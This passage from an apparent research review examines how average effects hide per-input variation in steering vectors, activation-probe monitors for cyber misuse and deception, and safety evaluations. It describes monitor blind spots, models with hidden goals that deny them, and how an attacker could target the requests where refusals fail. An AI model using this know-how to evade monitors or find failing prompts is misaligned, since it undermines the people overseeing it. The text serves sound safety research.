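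The comparison with random features is a weak test. Most features in a large dictionary rarely appear, so a feature could appear 10 times as often as a random one and still be missing from most prompts. Selecting the best predictors also favours common features, because a feature that appears in two prompts out of 100 can do little to predict scores in the other 98. Inputs can therefore differ considerably even when there is a core in this sense. For example, one prompt may count as toxic because of an insult and another because of a slur.

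Some of the core may also come from the data set. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the type of text, here film reviews. If the prompts had come from letters or news reports, a different feature might have looked like part of the core. As with failure rates, the apparent core depends on the population from which the inputs are drawn.

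### Homogeneity, clusters or uniqueness

If all inputs to a task used the same mechanism, a circuit found on any group of them would work equally well on the others. Sequence copying comes close to this, but IOI and entity binding do not. If every input used a unique mechanism, circuits found on one set of prompts would fail on new prompts of the same kind, and removing the few neurons that recur across inputs would do little damage, but for most tasks neither happens.

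The evidence best fits the view that inputs fall into groups, which share general machinery and some task-specific parts but use them differently. Within a group, a finding about the average circuit may well hold for single inputs, which would be conditional equivalence in Adolf and Fried's sense. Finer differences remain within groups, partly because inputs have different content and partly because the measurements are noisy. It is unclear how many groups there are and whether they have sharp boundaries. The prompts about lists of objects suggest a gradual change, since circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped most and transfer weakened as the positions moved apart.

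All of these studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly tasks with a one-word answer. They do not show whether refusals or deceptive answers in a much larger model fall into clusters. Extrapolating from the trend with size is also unsafe, because the direction of the trend depends on the measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that as the Pythia models grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the share of a circuit's edges common to all conditions fell from 74% to 27%, which made the larger models look more specialised. But when the researchers tested what the circuits did, the larger models looked less specialised, as the share of the benefit that carried over between conditions rose from 81% to 97%.

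## Average effects of interventions and effects on single inputs

To show that part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers usually run an experiment. They choose a model, an intervention (such as switching off an attention head), a metric and a dataset. Then they run each input with and without the intervention and report the mean change in the metric. If *Y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the metric on input *x* in an ordinary run and *Y*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is its value under the intervention, then

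effect on input *x*: *d*(*x*) = *Y*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) − *Y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

average effect = [*d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *d*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *d*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)] / *n*

Suppose an intervention raises the metric by 1.0 on 80% of inputs and lowers it by 2.0 on the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 2.0 = +0.4, which matches the effect on no individual input. A researcher who looked only at the average would not discover this by collecting more data. The effects have a standard deviation of 1.2, so with 1,000 inputs the standard error of the mean is about 0.04, and the researcher would report a highly significant improvement. If more than a third of the inputs were in the second group, the average effect would be negative.

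Daniel Tan's informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature was involved in the indirect object task only when the right answer was the second name mentioned, but it seemed important for the whole task because removing it changed the average over all the prompts. In the other, increasing the strength of a steering vector for support of gun rights smoothly raised the average, but a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. Opposite effects are more worrying for safety because the intervention makes some outputs worse.

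Tan recommends reporting the variance of the effects alongside their mean. That helps, but it doesn't show whether the intervention harmed any input. If an intervention raises the metric by 4.0 on 10% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, the mean and standard deviation are again 0.4 and 1.2. Researchers would do better to also report the share of inputs with negative effects.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

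The gun-rights example comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), in which Tan, Chanin and colleagues used 40 sets of two-option questions and two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from answers that showed it and answers that did not, applied the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit difference between the two answers. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the answers. They called an input "anti-steerable" if its logit difference fell as the strength rose.

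For every behaviour, some inputs were anti-steerable, and in several datasets nearly half were. In some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they built the vector. In those datasets, averaging separately for each label would bring the averages closer to the individual effects. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

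In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of building a steering vector on 36 datasets. All seven raised the logit difference on average, but it fell for about a third of inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Random noise explains little of this, because the logit difference is computed without sampling answers and vectors built from different random sets of 200 or more examples pointed in almost the same direction.

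Still, the third of inputs includes any decrease, however small, so the model's answer may have changed on fewer of them. A model that prefers an answer by 3.0 will still prefer it if the margin falls to 2.8. Braun and colleagues also used only Llama 2 7B, one of the two models in the earlier study, so their result is closer to a replication than to evidence about language models in general.

They found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026) concludes in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single straight direction is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. A steering vector is an average over inputs, so it may match few of them if they differ widely.

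The problem persists in more recent work. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard steering strengths. Raising the strength to 8 moved nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. The best vector for each of five datasets had a direction accuracy of 66% to 77%. For four of the five, the best vector came from a different dataset, which makes it doubtful that these vectors worked by changing the behaviours they were named after.

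*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activations already pointed away from the steering direction. A developer could check for this before steering. But the analysis sorted only failures, so it does not show how many prompts with such activations respond well.

### Running the same case both ways

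These studies count individual effects, which an ordinary medical trial cannot do because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where 50% of users click with the old design and 50% click with the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

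Kallus derives the limits of what such an experiment can show. Let *a* be the share of good outcomes without the change and *b* the share with it. The fraction of individuals harmed lies between

max(*a* − *b*, 0) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

For the website, this gives a range from 0 to 50%. A treatment that raises recovery from 21% to 49% could harm anywhere from none to 21% of patients. Recruiting more people does not narrow the range, though knowing more about each person can. The range shrinks to a single number only if what is known about each person is enough to predict their outcome with certainty under at least one of the two conditions.

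This almost never happens with people, but with a network, knowing the individual means having the full input, and the logit difference is then practically certain under both conditions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) are sceptical of reasoning about individual effects in patients, but allow an exception for a "fully deterministic and completely understood mechanistic system". A network's forward pass is deterministic, and researchers do not need to understand it because they can run it once under each condition.

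Sampling brings back part of the difficulty. Suppose that an input produces a harmful answer half the time, with or without an intervention. Repeated runs establish both rates, but not whether the intervention would have prevented one particular harmful answer. The website example has the same problem, with users instead of runs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the largest total. The method infers random numbers that could have produced the observed text, then reuses them with the intervention in place. The result depends on this account of sampling, since other procedures can give the same probabilities but different alternative texts. An auditor who has saved the random seed and the software could rerun the actual procedure instead.

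The effect of a component on one input also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two common ways of patching. Let *a* be the original prompt, *a*′ the corrupted one and *M* the component's activation. Then

effect of removing the component = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

effect of restoring it = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′)

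Restoring a component and removing it would have effects of equal size if its contribution just added to everything else. In GPT-2 small, restoring one head that copies the correct name raised the logit difference by 2.58 on average, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. Another head hurt performance in the intact model but helped once the main name-copying heads were disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare such reversals to a study in which alcohol promoted a stomach infection in younger people but protected older people against it.

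On 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs, disabling all 144 heads did less damage than disabling only the 26 heads in the published circuit. The other heads helped when the circuit was intact but pushed the model towards the wrong name when it was disabled.

Such interactions are not always large. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) changed one head in the same circuit and measured how much this altered the effect of a later head. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead switched the input to the whole network. An effect on a single input therefore means little unless the researcher says what replaced the component and what else changed.

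### What a claim about one prompt requires

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Its running example is refusal, including what happens when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) succeeds.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports |
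|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | Refusal can be predicted from these activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusals? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a different activation have produced a refusal on this jailbroken prompt? | The change would have worked in this one run |

An average effect belongs to the second level. It supports a claim about the mean change the tested edit produces over the tested prompts. It does not show that the component is necessary on any given prompt, that no other component could do the same job, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.

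Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual claim has three steps. The researcher infers the background conditions that produced the observed run, changes the variable of interest, and works out the result under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching performs only the second step, and they regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

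This seems too pessimistic for a simple edit to a recorded run. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had come from "The Colosseum is in". The weights and the input determine every activation, so apart from the random numbers used in sampling, there are no hidden conditions to infer. A researcher can make the replacement, rerun the model and see whether it produces "Rome".

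The warning is more persuasive when a claim goes beyond the effect of the edit, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To support this, a researcher would have to show that the edit changed the model's representation of harmfulness and nothing else relevant, which is much harder than showing that the edit produced a refusal.

Many papers leave the level of their claims unclear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Language models did most of the coding, partly by classifying verbs such as "encodes", so the figure is rough. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found that none of 10 papers had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal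 claims, and two human coders found no such section in a sample of 30.

### When the average is the right quantity

A developer who has to apply a steering vector to all traffic or to none may not care which inputs it helps. Dawid and Senn make this argument about medicine. They would treat a patient whenever treatment raises the recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics, because no other rule using the same information produces more recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that when the outcome is death, policies that give special weight to avoiding individual harm generally lead to more deaths.

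The argument also applies to language models when the metric measures what the developer cares about and the test inputs resemble the traffic. If a vector reduces harmful answers from 1.0% to 0.6% of requests, the developer can expect 4,000 fewer per million requests, even if some of the remaining ones are new. This is a good reason to use the vector, provided the new harmful answers are no more serious than the old ones.

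An average logit difference is a less reliable guide. In the invented example below, the logit difference measures how strongly a model favors refusing a harmful request over complying with it.

| Share of requests | Logit difference before and after | Chance of refusal before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 → 4 | 95% → 98% |
| 20% | 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% |
| All | 2.6 → 3.0 | 91% → 84% |

The average logit difference rises by 0.4, but the model refuses fewer harmful requests. The model was already very likely to refuse on most inputs, so a larger logit difference there barely changes how often it refuses. On the remaining inputs, the logit difference falls enough that the model goes from usually refusing to usually complying. A developer who wants to measure refusals should therefore average the refusal rates instead of the logit differences.

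Even an average of the right metric can mislead if the traffic changes. An attacker who discovers which requests belong to the 20% can send only those, and the refusal rate for the attacker's requests is then 27%, not 84%.

Developers also do not always have to apply an intervention to every input. In the original example, applying it only where it helps would give an average gain of 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, twice the gain from applying it everywhere. This approach follows from Dawid and Senn's own rule, which uses all the available information about each case. For a network, that information includes the entire input. But the developer has to know in advance which inputs will benefit. In some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the answer labels would help to predict this. Ordinary requests have no such labels, so the developer would need another predictor, or would have to generate and score answers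 with and without the intervention every time.

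## Internal monitors applied to single cases

A developer who wants to intervene only on some inputs has to predict which ones. A probe can do this with little extra compute, because it uses activations the model has already produced. The developer fits the probe to thousands of labelled conversations and then runs it on each new one. A single score may determine whether a user gets an answer or keeps an account.

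### From activations to a flag

The simplest monitor is a linear probe:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** lists the activations at one layer and token, **w** lists one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Fitting the probe sets **w** and *b*. The monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. With two activations, **h** = (1.5, 0.5), **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, so a monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would raise a flag.

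Developers often convert the score *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns 2.0 into 88%. That probability applies to the mix of examples in the training data. If half of those examples were harmful but only one real conversation in 10,000 is, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.07%, even if nothing else has changed.

Conversations have many tokens, so a monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt. Anthropic's monitor, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), keeps a running average while the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

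### What the error rates average over

The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful conversations a monitor flags. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless ones it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

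The AUROC compares conversations with each other, so it mixes differences between topics with differences within them, much as a cross-sectional correlation mixes differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose that 90% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones are about computer security, and that a probe detects only whether the topic is security. A harmful conversation outscores a harmless one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and ties in another 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either topic the AUROC is 0.5, so the probe can't help an operator decide which of two security conversations is harmful.

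The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested four kinds of probe on agents that had secretly been given a harmful side task. These are the results for agents running on the model Kimi K3:

| Probe | AUROC | Steps detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.89 | 16.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.94 | 30.5% |
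| Small transformer over many layers and tokens | 0.98 | 61.2% |
| Covariance of activations across tokens | 0.98 | 64.5% |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89, but at a strict threshold it missed five out of six steps labelled harmful. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because the researchers labelled every step after the agent first worked on its side task as harmful, including any innocent ones.

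### How much one flag proves

Detection and false-alarm rates do not tell an operator how likely a flag is to be correct. That also depends on how common misbehaviour is. Let π be the share of harmful conversations, *T* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are correct = π*T* / [π*T* + (1 − π)*F*]

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, about 0.9%, would be correct.

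This figure is itself an average. The 1% could come entirely from a 5% slice of traffic in which the monitor flags a fifth of harmless conversations, since 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If harmful conversations are spread evenly, the numbers per million are:

| Traffic | Harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% slice | 5 | 4.5 | 9,999 | 0.05% |
| Everything else | 95 | 85.5 | 0 | 100% |
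| All | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

An operator who treats every flag as 0.9% likely to be correct will be wrong about both groups, because flags from the slice are almost always false and flags from elsewhere are always correct. This assumes that harmful conversations are spread evenly. If all 100 occurred in the 5% slice, about 0.9% of flags from there would be correct and there would be no flags from anywhere else.

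A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by *T*/*F*, whatever the starting probability. This ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90 for the traffic as a whole but only 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 within the slice.

### One threshold on different kinds of traffic

Real monitors show similar gaps. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared a basic averaging probe with one that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Each probe had one fixed threshold.

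| Test prompts | Error | Basic probe | Ten-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% |

The basic probe fails on long prompts because a few high-scoring tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Changing the rule for combining scores largely fixed this. It helped much less with legitimate security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. A flag from the better probe on a short request multiplies the odds that the request is an attack by about 131 if the alternative is ordinary coding, but by only 14 if the alternative is a harmless security question.

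This gap was partly a choice. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, because they considered the second kind occasionally acceptable. This makes sense for a company that wants to disturb few customers overall, but it mostly disadvantages security professionals and students.

Reflection AI's monitor for cyber misuse varies even more. It is a recurrent probe, which updates a running memory at each token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then applied the same threshold to conversations from four sources. The last column below is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

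| Source of conversations | Harmful ones detected | Harmless ones flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from automated testing | 97.8% | 2.48% | 39 |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.93% | 13 |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.64% | 10 |
| Gray Swan, a security-testing company | 89.8% | 19.30% | 5 |

The monitor flagged 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.57 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 36%. The other figures are precise enough to show that detection rates were fairly similar across sources but false alarm rates differed more. A company that tested only on synthetic conversations would have expected about a third as many false alarms as were found in the deployment data.

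Published figures from live services are harder to interpret. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its monitor on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and that the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. These flag rates include correct flags as well as false alarms, but they still limit the share of flags that could be correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the final flags (0.01/0.05) and 0.2% of the probe's flags could be correct. It therefore makes sense for the probe's flag to lead only to a second check.

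### Different kinds of lie

Monitors for deception have to recognise something less well defined than a request for a cyberattack. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model simple factual statements, each paired once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

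Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers in six scenarios. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689, but it was 0.984 in a game where the model had been told to lie and 0.374 on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them. On those questions, a lie scored higher than an honest answer only 37% of the time, so a high score was weak evidence of honesty.

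In one of these cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who was asked whether the company had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to answers that don't fit the role, even true ones. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified the same answer correctly.

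The activations did contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes may have relied partly on superficial features of each dataset, but their success suggests that the default probe failed mainly because it was trained on a different population.

A natural remedy is to train a probe for each type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or evasion. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. The 0.797 is optimistic, because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. Specialised probes help somewhat if an operator knows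 what kind of lie to expect, but operators monitoring ordinary conversations usually don't know this.

The subject of the training examples seems to matter less. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about any one of geography, science or history detected lies about the other two perfectly. However, that experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and one template for all the lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Both results concern the subject of the training data, so they do not show that a trained probe is equally accurate on every subject, and the false alarms on security questions are evidence that it may not be.

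More varied training data also helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their probes were still getting better at detecting sabotage when they had used nearly all of them. They then tested probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. In one comparison, two versions gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. A monitor that reads only the text could not have told them apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

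The most striking difference was within a single version, which steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users on the free plan. The system prompt (the developer's instructions) identified the type of user. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe detected 94% of denials to business customers and 2% of denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right about the free users, since the model may not "believe" in that context that it has a hidden goal. If so, the label is wrong. Either way, a detection rate averaged over both groups would not describe the probe's performance on either one.

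### What anyone can guarantee about one conversation

Conformal prediction can guarantee a monitor's false alarm rate for any distribution of conversations. In a simple case, a developer scores 999 harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the next harmless conversation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

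Statisticians describe such guarantees in terms of prediction sets. For each conversation *x*, the monitor gives a set *C*(*x*) of labels that it has not ruled out, which may be "harmful", "harmless" or both. The set covers the truth if it includes the correct label *Y*. If α is the tolerated error rate, two different promises are possible:

marginal coverage: P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

conditional coverage: P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α for every *x*

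A marginal coverage guarantee applies only on average across conversations, whereas a conditional one applies to each conversation. A monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate in a 5% slice of traffic can meet the marginal guarantee while badly violating the conditional one.

An operator with a single flagged conversation would want the second promise. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees of this kind are known to be impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with L<sup>k</sup>-coverage control* (2025) explains that when features vary continuously, any method with strict conditional coverage must give trivial prediction sets. A monitor would have to leave both labels open, so the operator would learn nothing from it.

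The developer's sample almost certainly contains no other conversation exactly like *x*. Without assumptions, the labels at *x* could follow a different rule from those of similar conversations, and no finite sample would reveal it. Texts consist of discrete tokens, but long conversations almost never repeat, so the practical difficulty is the same as with continuous data. A developer can get around this by assuming that similar conversations have similar labels, but then has to defend that assumption and the measure of similarity.

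It is also unclear what a false-alarm rate for one conversation would mean. Activations barely change between runs, so a given probe either always flags a fixed transcript or never does. Any rate between 0 and 100% describes a group to which someone has assigned the transcript. The rates for "harmless conversations", "harmless conversations about security" and "questions from students about old data breaches" may all differ and all be correct.

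Barber and colleagues look for achievable guarantees between the two extremes, such as protecting every group that makes up at least a certain share of traffic. A group with 5% of harmless traffic can have at most 20 times the overall false-alarm rate, so a developer can keep every group of at least that size at or below 1% by holding the overall rate to 0.05%. But stricter thresholds also miss more harmful passages. When Alfano and colleagues tightened their threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless validation conversations instead of 5%, detection of harmful passages fell from 93.1% to 65.0%.

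Multicalibration is a more selective option. A monitor that reports probabilities is calibrated if, among all conversations to which it gives the probability *v*, a share *v* really are harmful. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) points out that this is only a marginal guarantee. Multicalibration requires the same to hold, at least approximately, within every group *g* in a chosen collection:

E[*Y* | *f*(*X*) = *v*, *X* in *g*] ≈ *v*

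where *f*(*X*) is the reported probability and *Y* is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The groups may overlap. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) also allows partial membership, which would suit a conversation that is mostly about programming but partly about security.

In the worked example, a calibrated monitor could report 0.9% for every flag. If the collection of groups included the troublesome 5% of traffic and the remaining 95%, a multicalibrated monitor would have to report about 0.05% for flags from the troublesome traffic and nearly 100% for flags from the rest. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and describes it as a compromise between calibration for groups and matching each individual's own probability. Multicalibration resembles Adolf and Fried's conditional equivalence.

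The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, so someone has to suspect that security questions are a problem before the monitor can correct for them. The guarantee also requires labelled data from each group. With only 0.05% of flags correct, reviewers would have to read about 2,200 flagged conversations from the 5% slice to find one that was harmful. Checking only the false-alarm rate is much easier, since a few hundred harmless conversations per group are enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 20%.

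### Using a conversation as its own baseline

Just as psychologists subtract each person's mean, an operator could subtract the average of a conversation's earlier scores from its latest one. For a linear probe, this gives

(**w** · **h**<sub>now</sub> + *b*) − (**w** · **h**<sub>earlier</sub> + *b*) = **w** · (**h**<sub>now</sub> − **h**<sub>earlier</sub>)

where **h**<sub>earlier</sub> is the average of the earlier activations. The constant *b* cancels, and so does anything that raises the score by the same amount throughout the conversation, such as its topic. Four invented conversations show what this gains and loses if the threshold is 2.5 for both the raw score and the rise:

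| Conversation | Earlier average | Latest score | Rise | Raw score | Rise above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless security lesson | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
| Cooking, then a harmful request | −2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Missed | Detected |
| Harmful from the first turn | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | Detected | Missed |
| Cooking, then a harmless security question | −2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | False alarm | False alarm |

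The third conversation is the serious problem, because the method assumes that the earlier turns were harmless. In the test data of Alfano and colleagues, the method would often have little harmless text to use. Of roughly 1,370 harmful conversations from synthetic and vendor sources, only 91 had more than 8,000 tokens before the first harmful passage, although the typical conversation in the whole test set was about 19,000 tokens long. Conversations written to test a monitor may turn harmful sooner than real ones.

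Even the harmless parts of a harmful conversation can make a poor baseline. The same monitor flagged 21.0% of harmless passages in conversations that also contained harm, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless ones. Some of these flags were probably correct, since many of the passages seemed harmful when the researchers inspected them. The probe's running memory may explain others. In either case, subtracting those passages as a baseline would remove part of the signal.

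A short history also makes the baseline noisy. If scores vary independently around a stable level, subtracting the average of *n* earlier scores multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/*n*), an increase of 41% with one earlier score and 5% with ten. The level may not be stable, because activations change along a text even when nothing harmful happens. Subtraction also corrects only for differences in level, so it cannot fix a probe whose scores are reversed, like the one that gave honest answers higher scores than lies.

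Hollinsworth and colleagues instead compare what is in effect the same case under two conditions, without relying on earlier turns. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, insert the answer "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that affects both scores equally, even if the conversation was harmful from the start.

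The method still depends on how the model processes the added question. When the researchers tried three questions on agents with hidden tasks, the AUROC of a single probe varied by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters), but by no more than 0.06 on models with 9 billion or more. On longer tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because more general questions caused too many false alarms.

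## Safety evaluations and the spread of failure across inputs

Monitors check conversations while people are using a model. Before release, developers and outside testers run safety evaluations, which usually end in one number, such as a harmful answer to 1% of prompts. If *q*(*x*) is the share of the reference population that input *x* makes up, and *p*(*x*) is again the model's failure probability on it, the number is an estimate of

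failure rate = Σ<sub>x</sub> *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

Very different values of *p*(*x*) can give the same rate.

### Two models with a 1% failure rate

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts, once each, and gets 100 harmful answers. The model may be "even", failing on every prompt 1% of the time, or "patchy", always failing on 100 of the prompts and never on the other 9,900. As in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, one answer per prompt doesn't show which kind of model it is. The tester can find out by rerunning only the 100 prompts that failed.

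| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 10,000 prompts | about 100 | 100 |
| Failures when the tester reruns those 100 | about 1 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one failure if a user sends one random prompt 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure if a user sends 100 independently drawn prompts | 63% | 63% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>. A user who repeats one prompt to the patchy model has a 1% chance of having picked a bad one, and repeating it doesn't change the result. Anyone can therefore get a harmful answer from the even model by repeating any prompt enough times, but getting one from the patchy model requires finding one of the 100 bad prompts, which then works every time.

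The rerun also measures cases in between. Let *m* be the failure rate and *r* the share of failed prompts that fail again. A prompt fails twice in a row with probability *p*(*x*)², so *r* = E[*p*²]/E[*p*], and the variance of *p*(*x*) across prompts is *m*(*r* − *m*). The total variance of the scores is *m*(1 − *m*), so the share of it that lies between prompts is

(*r* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. It is 0 for the even model and 1 for the patchy one. If 30 of the 100 failed prompts fail again, it is 0.29/0.99, or about 0.29.

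*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a code benchmark. With pass-or-fail scores, *r* is never smaller than the intraclass correlation, so a model that failed one of these coding tasks would usually fail it again. The failures were closer to patchy than to even, though coding results may not be a good guide to how harmful answers are spread across inputs.

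### Questions, wordings and samples

Users word the same request differently. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore splits the variance of a model's scores into differences between questions, differences between wordings of the same question, and differences between repeated answers to the same wording. A 1% failure rate can come entirely from any one of these sources, and two follow-up tests on a failed prompt are enough to identify which one.

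| Source of the failures | Same prompt fails again | New paraphrase fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling: every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 1% |
| Wording: 1% of each question's wordings always fail | 100% | 1% |
| Question: 1% of questions always fail, however worded | 100% | 100% |

A tester who only reruns the exact text could not tell the last two rows apart. If the question is the problem, the developer should look at the content of the request, whereas a problem with the wording is more likely to come from some odd feature of the text.

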